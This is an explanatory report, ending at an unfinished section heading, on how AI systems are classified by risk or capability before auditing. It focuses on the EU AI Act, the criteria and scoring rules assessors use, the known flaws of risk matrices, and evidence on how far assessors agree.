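# Sorting AI systems by risk or capability before an audit: the EU AI Act and India's approach compared

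## Why AI systems are sorted before they are audited

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, the model inside it or the organisation behind it. The auditor checks the subject against stated criteria and documents the findings. Regulators and auditors can't examine every system closely, so they usually sort systems into categories first and use the category to decide how deep the examination goes. Some schemes sort by what a system is for and whom it could hurt, others by what the underlying model can do.

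A company might run three AI systems: one that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, a chatbot that answers customers' questions about deliveries and refunds, and a coding agent that writes and changes the company's own software with little supervision. The company has two people who could audit these systems, and a thorough audit of any one would occupy both of them for months. If they split their time evenly, they will examine none of the systems well, so it helps to decide beforehand which one deserves most of their time.

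Auditors have to choose which AI systems to examine because audits take money and skilled people. *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* (Nandi, 2025) reports that Pymetrics, which sells AI-scored games for screening job applicants, gave a Northeastern University team a US$104,465 grant for an audit of one hiring algorithm. For audits of the companies that build the most advanced models, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff a regime like the one before the Massachusetts legislature, which would require a compliance audit every year and an evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs expertise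 to match every role on the development team. The shortage may be milder for CV-screening tools, whose auditors need employment law and statistics more than knowledge of how to train a large model.

Audits also cost more when they are meant to provide more confidence, because the auditor takes less on trust and has to check more. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect automation to remove some of that cost but never all of it, and they conclude that auditing effort needs to be allocated efficiently.

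### Audits, evaluations, conformity assessments and certificates

ISO/IEC's international vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines an audit as a process of gathering relevant information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. Those requirements have to exist before the audit starts, or the auditor would not know what to look for. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) also requires the auditor to be independent and to report the result to the people it concerns. But it also allows for "risk audits", which are open-ended inquiries into how a system works and what could go wrong, alongside compliance audits, which compare the system with fixed rules.

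The CV tool illustrates the difference between an audit and an evaluation. Suppose a tester feeds it a thousand pairs of applications, each pair identical except for the candidate's name, and records how often the tool ranks the two differently. That is an evaluation, which Brundage and colleagues define as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation operating it. An auditor would compare the tester's figure with a criterion, such as a legal limit on disparities between groups, ask what the company did about any disparity, and sign a finding.

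Much of what is called auditing stops at measurement. Nandi describes one study by MIT researchers as a seminal audit. It tested three commercial gender classifiers and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The vendors quickly improved their products, as Mökander and colleagues note, so measurement alone can have a substantial effect. Measurement is also better developed than auditing. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), evaluations of what models can do are almost ubiquitous, though very uneven in rigour, while AI auditing is "still immature".

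A conformity assessment demonstrates that something meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC use the term for a range of activities, including testing, inspection and certification. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses it more narrowly. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, limits the term to the requirements for high-risk systems, a category reserved mainly for sensitive uses. If the customer chatbot falls outside that category, it needs no conformity assessment, though the company can still audit it.

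Certification is a statement by an independent third party that the requirements are met. ISO/IEC calls the statement a "declaration" when the maker issues it. The best-known certificates concern management systems. *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from IAF, the former international association for accreditation, gives the examples of ISO 9001 and, for information security, ISO/IEC 27001. An audit may lead to a certificate, but Mökander and colleagues insist that "auditing does not equal certification", since a certificate also needs predefined standards and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. Companies have reason to obscure this difference. Nandi recounts that after a consultancy audited HireVue's hiring assessments, the report was available only under a non-disclosure agreement, and HireVue published a partial quotation suggesting that the audit had found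 its products free of bias. A customer could easily have mistaken that for a certificate.

It also matters who does the auditing, but Nandi and the ISO/IEC standard define the types of auditor differently. For Nandi, a company's own staff perform first-party audits, outside contractors hired by the company perform second-party audits, and independent bodies such as newspapers and rights groups perform third-party audits. The ISO/IEC standard classifies auditors by who controls them and what interest they have in the product. A consultant controlled by the provider still counts as first party, while a second party is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. If the vendor of a CV tool hires a consultant and controls the work, the result is therefore a second-party audit for Nandi but a first-party audit under the standard. The Pymetrics audit is a second-party audit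 in Nandi's scheme. Its classification under the standard is less certain, because the researchers had editorial freedom but had to take negative findings to the company first.

### What the auditor examines

Mökander and colleagues divide audits of large language models (models trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word) into audits of governance, the model and the application.

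A governance audit covers the organisation's procedures, its quality management, and who is responsible for what when something fails. It requires the widest access, to documents, staff and training data. In a model audit, the auditor tests the trained model before anyone builds it into a product. Mökander and colleagues suggest assessing its performance, its robustness to unexpected input, its truthfulness, and how easily an attacker could extract training data from it. They acknowledge that such tests have limits. Even a high score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions from 38 domains, gives no assurance that the model will be truthful in a specialised field.

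In an application audit, the auditor checks that the finished product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the developer intended for the model, then studies how the product affects the people who come into contact with it. The auditor often doesn't need access to the model's internals, because they can compare its inputs with its outputs.

These audits depend on one another. The company in the example can give an auditor access to its own procedures and its three applications, but if it bought the models from outside, only their developers can give access to those. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model or system it builds on. They also warn against testing one component in isolation and judging the whole by the result, which they call an abstraction error. Harm can come from the software around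 a model, from weak security, or from how a company makes decisions.

Mökander and colleagues propose making governance and model audits compulsory for every provider of a large language model and using application audits more selectively. This proposal already involves deciding where to focus auditing. Few developers build large models, but far more products are built on them, so the need to choose what to audit is greatest among the products.

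### Model, system and use

For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found the boundary between "model" and "system" persistently unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure in which those numbers are used). A system is the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act (in the online collection *AI Act Documents*), which makes the same distinction, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. The coding agent is a system on this view. The European Commission reasons that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose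 model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) and usually has some form of interface.

Use, which is also a separate matter, means what people do with the system, on whom, and with what consequences. The Act addresses use mainly through the "intended purpose", the use that the provider (roughly, whoever develops the system and puts it on the market) specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

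All three of the company's systems could run on the same model, and that model might sometimes make false statements. The chatbot could invent a refund rule, and the company would have to apologize to the customer. The CV tool could remove a qualification from a candidate's record, and the candidate could miss out on an interview. The coding agent, if it has permission to change live databases, could wrongly identify records as obsolete and delete them. Although they share a model, the systems differ in their tasks, their permissions, and whether a person checks the output before it takes effect.

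Courts and regulators have already had to decide where in this chain a fault lies. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the application AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court faulted the system's developer rather than the underlying model because components of the system had drawn out the behaviour. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model, and the service returned once OpenAI had added disclosures. These changed the service, but the personal data may already have been embedded in the model, where the disclosures could not remove it. An auditor who examined only the model would probably have missed the problem with AlienChat, and one who examined only the service could have missed the problem with ChatGPT.

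### Risk and capability

The European Commission's text of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose the chatbot misleads one customer in fifty about a delivery date and the CV tool wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in fifty. The probabilities are equal, but losing a job is a more severe harm than getting a parcel late. Now suppose the coding agent destroys customer data once in 100,000 tasks. Whether that is a greater risk than the CV tool poses depends on how one weighs rare disasters against smaller, more frequent harms, which the definition does not specify.

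Capability is what a model can do, whatever people use it for. A model that can find security holes in software has that capability whether its user wants to fix the holes or exploit them. Capability is therefore connected to risk but distinct from it. Brundage and colleagues define the "frontier" of AI by capability rather than by computing power or research spending, because they consider capabilities more directly relevant to the risks. A model or system belongs to their frontier if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best. One that doesn't improve will eventually leave the frontier as others overtake it, even though it can still do as much harm as before.

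### Sorting by use, sorting by capability

A scheme that sorts by use ranks products by what they do and whom they affect. It would probably put the CV tool first among the company's three systems, because that tool affects people's livelihoods. A scheme that sorts by capability ranks the underlying models. If the coding agent runs on one of the most advanced models available and the CV tool on a small program that only ranks text, the coding agent, or at least its model, comes first. The EU AI Act sorts systems by use and general-purpose models by capability. India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, called for risk-based classification in guidelines on AI security audits, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). The scheme has four tiers, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines,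 sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026).

This kind of sorting is much older than AI. Product safety law has long matched scrutiny to risk, with medical devices as the standard example. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, an ordinary wheelchair falls into class I and a pacemaker into class III, with two classes in between. The makers of most class I devices may declare conformity themselves, but an independent "notified body" must examine a pacemaker before it is sold. The AI Act borrows much of this system, including notified bodies and the CE mark. Auditors separately developed a similar practice. Financial auditors cannot check every transaction, so they put most of their work into the accounts where a serious misstatement is most likely, and internal audit departments base their yearly plans on a ranking of the organisation's risks.

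A pacemaker has one function, and that function determines its class. Mökander and colleagues observe that technology audits have historically dealt with systems like this, built for a specific function in a well-defined setting, such as analysing radiology images or detecting corporate fraud. A general-purpose model has no single function that could determine its class. Anyone who wants to classify it before it becomes a product needs another criterion, and the obvious candidate is its capabilities.

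## Choosing the criteria and combining them into a category

Sorting most AI systems takes more than one criterion, and whoever sorts them has to decide how to combine the answers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published one of the broadest sets of criteria. Its framework for classifying AI systems (OECD, 2022) describes a system along five dimensions: People & Planet, Economic Context, Data & Input, AI model, and Task & Output. Each has its own criteria, and those for People & Planet cover the system's users, the other people with a stake in it, whether people can opt out, and human rights. The OECD offers the framework as a baseline for registries, sector rules and risk assessments. The framework does not assign a tier, so two people could use it to describe the CV tool identically and still disagree about whether the tool needs an audit.

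### Purpose and data

The intended purpose is the easiest criterion to observe because the provider writes it down, but what the provider writes can differ from how the system is used. A provider can describe a CV-ranking tool as software that "helps recruiters organise applications", even if its rankings determine in practice who gets an interview, and customers can use a product in ways the provider never described.

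AI systems without a clear purpose can be hard to classify by intended use. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, observed 11 employees of a large industrial company as they used a web questionnaire to classify their own AI projects under the EU AI Act, then logged another 67 who did it alone. The observed employees answered more confidently when their system had a clearly defined purpose. Those whose systems had many functions or were still in development often struggled. Several also misclassified their systems because they considered possible misuse when answering a question about intended use.

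Data sensitivity measures how much harm could result if someone leaked or misused the information a system processes. The deployer usually knows most about this, since the model's developer may never see what customers enter. Assessors can underrate sensitivity if they consider only the data the system was designed to handle. The company's delivery chatbot needs only an order number, but some customers will also say that the parcel contains medication and why they take it.

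### Harm and reach

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, examine why severity and probability, the two parts of the Act's definition of risk, are both hard to measure. Severity, or how bad the harm would be, is hard to measure partly because some harms leave no visible evidence. A person whose private data leaks, for example, may suffer mainly from the fear of what others will do with it. The same loss also matters more to some people than to others, and there is no common unit for comparing harms. When the European Commission assessed the Act's likely impact, it concluded that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money, although an EU court once ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with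 rights, which doesn't require putting a monetary value on them. The people best placed to judge severity are often those who would suffer the harm, but they seldom take part in the classification.

Likelihood depends on what counts as the event. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in one conversation out of 10,000. Harm is unlikely in any single conversation, but if the chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a year, the company should expect about ten harmful ones, and a year without any is almost impossible. The provider or deployer holds the logs needed to estimate the rate, but may prefer not to estimate it. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation gives the lowest risk. A company that collects little data can report that it has observed no harm and put the probability at zero. A more cautious assessor would use the upper end of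 the range consistent with the data. After 1,000 trials without harm, that upper end is still about three in 1,000, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. For events that have never happened, such as an AI system helping someone to build a biological weapon, there is no observed frequency on which to base an estimate.

The number of people a system affects can differ greatly from its number of users. The CV tool might have five users, all recruiters, and affect 20,000 applicants. Providers can easily count user accounts, but these counts understate the reach of specialised software, such as a system that helps to run a power grid and may have a dozen users. Company size is no better a guide. Hindustan Times reports that CERT-In's guidelines do not relax the standards for high-risk and critical systems for small firms and startups.

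Reversibility is whether someone can undo the harm, and how soon. If the coding agent deletes customer records, the company can restore them if it kept a backup and notices in time. The deployer is usually the one who can check this. Assessors can easily overlook the consequences of a wrong record. A bank can remove a false fraud warning from an account in a minute, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment.

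### Autonomy, tools and the model itself

Autonomy is how much a system does before a person checks its work. The provider can describe the intended arrangement, but only someone at the deployer's workplace can see what happens in practice. A recruiter who approves 200 of the CV tool's rankings a day without opening an application isn't checking its work, even if the provider intended them to.

Access to tools covers what a system can do beyond producing text, such as reading files, sending payments or running code. An auditor can usually list the tools from the system's configuration. But an administrator can change that configuration in minutes, and permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read confidential files and send email can leak the files. An agent that can run code may also reach tools missing from the auditor's list.

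The last two criteria, training compute and test scores, describe the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP. It is useful early on because the developer knows it, at least roughly, before anyone has tested the model. But compute measures ability only indirectly. A later developer may get the same ability from less compute, and better tools can make a finished model more capable without further training. Test scores are closer to what a regulator wants to know, and anyone with access to the model can produce them. But they understate the model's ability if the tester makes too little effort to draw it out, and can overstate it if the model saw the questions in training.

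### Four ways of reaching a category

A legal list names the uses that belong in a category. The EU AI Act's list includes recruitment, so the provider of the CV tool can work out its likely position without estimating a probability, because lawmakers have already weighed the risks. A list therefore suits a law with heavy penalties, where companies need to know in advance what applies to them. It works badly for uses that nobody foresaw, which stay outside until someone amends it. It also shifts disagreement from the risks to the meaning of words. The employees in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues had trouble with "safety component", which the Act and the EU's machinery regulation define differently. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions.

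A numerical threshold needs only one quantity. The EU AI Act, for example, sets a threshold for general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A threshold works well when the quantity is easy to measure, hard to dispute and reasonably well connected to the harm. But it treats two nearly identical models differently if they fall on opposite sides of it, and it gives developers a reason to stop just short. It therefore works better as a first filter than as a final judgement.

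A weighted score multiplies the assessor's rating of each factor by a weight and adds up the results. Under the worst-factor rule, the highest single rating decides the tier. The two methods can give very different answers. For example, an AI controller might set the chlorine dose in the water supply of a village of 150 people. An assessor scores four factors from 1 (lowest) to 4. Severity gets a 4, because a wrong dose could kill someone. Likelihood gets a 1, because a mechanical limiter on the pump would stop most errors. The number of people affected also gets a 1, as does data sensitivity, since the controller processes no personal data. The assessor also scores a company's delivery chatbot, which often gets small things wrong.

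| | Severity | Likelihood | People affected | Data sensitivity | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine controller | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 4 |
| Delivery chatbot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |

The controller's average of 1.75 is a quarter of the way up the scale and ranks it below the chatbot, but the worst-factor rule puts it in the top tier.

Giving severity more weight doesn't help much. If severity has weight *w* and the other three factors share the rest, the controller's score is 4*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 + 3*w*. It reaches 3.5, and so rounds up to 4, only when *w* is at least five sixths. The other three factors then share at most one sixth of the weight, so the assessor might as well sort by severity alone.

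Engineers do use rules that let a good score cancel a bad one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, under which engineers rank a hazard for severity, for exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and for how well the driver can control it, then add the ranks. A hazard with the highest severity needs no special safety level if it also has the lowest exposure and is the easiest to control. Adding the ranks is defensible because the factors also offset one another in practice, as when a driver prevents an accident by braking. In the village, the pump's limiter reduces the danger in the same way, as long as it works. The absence of personal data processing in the controller lowers the average by just as much, but it doesn't make a poisoned water supply any safer.

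Krisper also objects to adding or multiplying such scores, because the result has no clear meaning. The scores are ordinal, so they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

The weights contain judgements that are easy to overlook. In 2018 Austria's employment service introduced a weighted score for the job prospects of unemployed people. Its designers derived the weights from historical data, and Krisper recounts that women received lower scores than men. The dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines test results for AI models and makes one such judgement visible by letting users change the weight given to a model's capability. This is more open, but two users can then give the same model different scores.

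A weighted score is the right rule when strength on one factor makes up for weakness on another. It also helps order systems within a tier, where a mistake usually just causes a delay. The worst-factor rule is right when any one of the factors would justify a close audit by itself, and when missing a dangerous system is worse than doing an unnecessary audit. High likelihood doesn't justify a close audit by itself. If the rule included it, a spelling checker that constantly makes trivial mistakes would score 4 for likelihood and land in the top tier with the chlorine controller.

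The worst-factor rule also fills the top tier quickly as assessors add factors. If each factor independently has a one in ten chance of scoring 4, about 34% of systems reach the top tier with four factors and about 69% with eleven. With 69% in the top tier, auditors again have too many systems to examine closely.

### Taking severity before likelihood

When the factors are severity and probability, the standard method is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the products, which gives the expected harm. In the earlier example, the CV tool wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in 50, and the coding agent destroys customer data once in 100,000 tasks. If each wrongful rejection counts as one unit of harm, the CV tool's expected harm is 0.02 per qualified applicant. The coding agent's expected harm per task equals this only if one loss of data is as bad as 2,000 wrongful rejections.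 If the company thinks it is as bad as 500, the CV tool ranks first.

Gasiola and colleagues point out that this method can put extreme but improbable harms in the lowest category. They describe an alternative, "severity-first" approach, in which the regulator sets a minimum severity and estimates probabilities only for the systems above it. The coding agent would meet that minimum and be assessed further, whereas a "probability-first" regulator would exclude it without considering how severe the harm could be. The two approaches therefore produce different sets of high-risk systems. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act implies the severity-first approach, combined with a balancing of the harm against the system's purpose and the burden of regulation. This is their interpretation, since the Act doesn't prescribe a method of calculation. Starting with severity also helps anyone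 short of auditors, because probability often takes more work to estimate.

### Risk matrices and their critics

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a table with one factor on each axis. Each cell has a preset rating, such as low, medium or high. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, each axis typically has three to eight bands.

Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size, which he calls range compression, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

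Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated with a matrix from an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but an ounce counts as negligible in severity, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high. Over a week, the first leak loses 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. An AI risk matrix could similarly underrate a delivery chatbot that slightly misleads thousands of people.

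Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out his argument. Suppose that each hazard's frequency and severity add up to a fixed number, say 0.75, and that anything above 0.5 on either scale counts as high. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 gets a medium rating because one value is high. Its risk, the product of the two, is 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 gets a low rating, although its risk is 0.14. With these numbers, every medium hazard is a smaller risk than every low one, so an auditor would do better ranking them at random. This inverse relationship between frequency and severity is common in practice because people work hardest to prevent accidents that are both frequent and severe.

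To test how much this matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Range compression was clear, as the calculated risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix ranked the real infections in the right order, and the reversal appeared only when the researchers added invented data points that fitted the same trend. They concluded that the practical problem was limited, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

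Their data also raise doubt about the critics' standard, which is to multiply frequency by severity. By that standard, TT virus, to which they assign the lowest severity, has a risk of 3 and HIV a risk of 0.1, but few blood banks would worry about TT virus first. When a matrix and a multiplication disagree, the multiplication isn't always the better guide to what needs attention.

Talbot, a practitioner who defends matrices, agrees with most of the criticism but thinks the critics learned little about real use because they tested poorly defined matrices in isolation from the information people put into them. He is partly right. An organisation can remove much of the ambiguity by defining its bands in numbers, for example a likelihood between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 a year, as the UK Ministry of Defence suggests. But this doesn't remove range compression. If each band on both axes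 spans a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can still differ by almost a factor of 100.

People also make mistakes when they use risk matrices. A leaflet from Cambridge University's Winton Centre summarises the experiments in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021). Members of the public who compared risks with one common kind of matrix got only 7 of 18 comparisons right. Colours also biased their decisions towards moving a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this preference. A company with the same bias might spend its safety budget on moving a system just across a tier border when the same money would reduce more risk elsewhere. A review of 30 oil-industry papers in the Journal of Petroleum Technology also lists centering bias, the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. Under a worst-factor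 rule, an assessor who is reluctant to give a 4 keeps a system out of the top tier.

Range compression is a less serious fault than a reversed ranking when deciding how deeply to audit, because auditors have only a few depths to choose from, while a reversed ranking leads them to focus on the wrong system. A matrix is therefore reasonable for a first rough sort if someone then checks the frequent, mild harms by adding them up.

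### How far assessors agree

These rules are less useful if two assessors would score the same system differently. The OECD (2021) asked, in a consultation on its draft framework, whether people could use the core criteria to classify AI systems "consistently & reliably". Results from 2026 research are mixed, and most concern parts of systems, such as single threats or single replies.

The closest test on whole systems is *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), in which five AI ethics experts judged the risk level of two open-source systems under the EU AI Act. All five rated a CV-ranking tool high-risk. The other system outlines organs and tissues in medical scans and also predicts body statistics from them. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell. The researchers had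 picked this system because the fact that decided its category was open to dispute, so the split is weak evidence of how often experts disagree in general. The experts were not lawyers, and they had already seen a software tool rate both systems high-risk, which may have increased their agreement.

Experts can also disagree about the separate factors. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used a detailed scale and trained together for 90 minutes beforehand. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 is poor, they still reached only 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. They disagreed more about replies on suicide than those on attention disorders. In interviews, they attributed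 their ratings to different clinical philosophies, which more training would probably not have removed.

Their ratings of severity and likelihood were also highly correlated, at 0.91. They seem to have formed one overall impression of danger and used it for both ratings. If assessors of AI systems do the same, both axes of a matrix reflect the same impression, and a weighted score counts it twice.

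Eight raters in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) agreed much more closely than the psychiatrists did. They assessed 25 security threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Each rater filled in 21 items per threat, and the researchers calculated the severity band from the answers. Agreement on the bands was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although with so few threats the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.98. The psychiatrists also had separate factors and written descriptions, so a detailed form can't fully explain the difference. The kind of question is a more likely explanation. Whether an attacker needs a password is largely a matter of fact, but a rater's view of how much harm a clumsy reply might do to a suicidal person depends on what they believe about therapy. If so, assessors should agree more readily about a system's tools and permissions than about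 the severity of its harms.

Small disagreements between assessors matter more under some rules than others. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level in 96.7%. A one-level difference in one factor moves an average of four factors by only 0.25. But if a second assessor gives the chlorine controller a 3 for severity, the worst-factor rule drops it a whole tier. Krisper notes that in the car industry, dropping from the highest safety level to the next can halve the development effort.

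The two assessors in that study disagreed mostly when a company's documents described a control but nothing in the files showed it in operation. In doubtful cases, they cautiously chose the lower score for the control. When scoring risk, the cautious choice would be the higher score.

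## Classifying a system by its use under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act leaves most classification to the provider, who answers a series of legal questions about what a system is for. People often summarise the possible results as a pyramid. On the European Commission's *AI Act* page, unacceptable risk is at the top, followed by high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk.

The pyramid is only a summary of the Act. A provider has to check whether the product is an AI system, whether the Act bans the practice, whether the system belongs to a regulated product, whether its use is on a list of high-risk uses and, if so, whether an exemption applies. No article requires the provider to estimate the system's overall risk and pick one of four levels. The provider separately checks whether it has to tell people that they are dealing with AI, so a high-risk system can also carry the duties that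 the pyramid shows one level down. General-purpose models have their own rules and are not in the pyramid.

In the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended several of the classification tests and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the main classification articles as they stood on 27 July 2026, after the amendment.

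### AI systems and banned practices

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), not every software application or automated decision-making system qualifies. A script that rejects every job application without a phone number follows a rule that a person wrote rather than inferring one, so it is probably outside the Act, even though it can keep someone from getting a job. The Act does cover a tool that learned to rank applicants from past hiring decisions. Because this definition applies before anyone considers a system's use, it can exclude a harmful system based on how it works.

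The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or those developed solely for scientific research. It does cover providers outside the EU if they sell their systems in the EU or if people there use the output.

If the Act applies, the provider turns to Article 5, which bans certain practices outright. The European Commission counts nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database, and recognising people's emotions in workplaces and schools. The bans can be narrower than they sound. A call centre may not use AI to read its employees' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. If it uses the same software on its customers, that ban doesn't apply, but the system is on the list of high-risk uses.

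The ninth ban, added by the European Union's amending regulation, took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A company that sells an image generator for advertising therefore can't rely on that purpose alone. It has to know what the generator can produce and how easily users can get around the safeguards. Most of the Act's rules for systems depend on intended purpose, but this one depends partly on capability. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

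### Regulated products and their safety components

Under Article 6, a system that isn't banned can be high-risk in two ways. The first concerns products covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires a third-party conformity assessment. AI that controls a pacemaker meets the second condition because a notified body must examine the pacemaker. The same kind of software would not meet it in a product whose maker only has to declare conformity.

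The term "safety component" confused employees in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues. The European Union explains in the Omnibus that the old definition was not clear enough for providers to apply and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new definition, a component counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for user assistance, convenience, efficiency or other aspects unrelated to safety doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

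In a lift, for example, software that detects a person standing in the doorway is a safety component because it has a safety purpose. Software that decides which lift to send to which floor normally isn't, because it only shortens the wait. The maker of a system that adjusts how fast the doors close may describe it as a way to save time, but if a fault could make the doors crush someone's hand, the system is a safety component under the exception for dangerous failures. The provider therefore has to consider how the component could fail as well as what it is for.

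Two smaller changes also narrow this route. A third-party assessment no longer makes a product's AI high-risk if the product needs it only because of risks that don't affect health or safety, such as radio interference. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly. An AI safety component in a factory robot can still be high-risk, but the detailed requirements will be in the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add them there, with a level of protection consistent with the Act, so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

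### The uses listed in Annex III

The other route to the high-risk category is the list in Annex III. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list names specific uses within each area, so belonging to an area isn't enough to make a system high-risk. It includes credit scoring of individuals but not financial fraud detection, and pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not car insurance. It also includes systems designed to influence how people vote, but not those that plan a campaign's delivery routes.

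The CV tool clearly falls under Annex III, which lists systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated job matching and ranking as an example, and explains that such systems are listed because they may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. The delivery chatbot and the coding agent do not fall under any entry on the list as long as the company uses them as described.

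The chlorine controller is very probably high-risk too, because Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water. The village's small population lowered the controller's average score but does not affect its classification here, because the list sets no minimum number of people affected. A hiring tool is likewise on the list however few people its customer recruits.

The size of the population is considered at an earlier stage, when the Commission decides whether to add a use to Annex III. Under Article 7, it can add uses that are at least as risky as those already there. It must take account of how widely people use the system, what data it processes, how autonomously it acts, whether a person can override it, whether those affected can opt out, and how easily someone could reverse the result. These are largely the criteria an assessor would use to score a single system, applied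 to a whole type of use. Under the Act, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

The Commission can only add uses within the eight existing areas. Writing software for an ordinary company isn't in any of them, so the Commission could not add the coding agent, however much damage such agents caused. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to change the law to add it.

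### Whose description of the purpose counts

Both routes depend on the intended purpose, which the provider's documents define. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission tries to stop providers from exploiting this. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The limits have to be clear and consistent in every document, so a sentence in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude hiring if the sales material shows a recruiter using the product.

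The Commission's reading could affect many general-purpose assistants. Under it, for example, a chatbot sold for "all your office work" that can read and compare CVs is high-risk unless its provider excludes recruitment and the other listed uses throughout its documents. Otherwise, the provider would have to meet all the high-risk duties for a product that most customers use to write emails. Providers will probably respond with long lists of exclusions, which help with classification but do little for an applicant whose CV a recruiter pastes into the chatbot anyway. The recruiter would then be misusing the chatbot, and foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, though a customer who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose may take on the provider's duties.

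### The exemption in Article 6(3)

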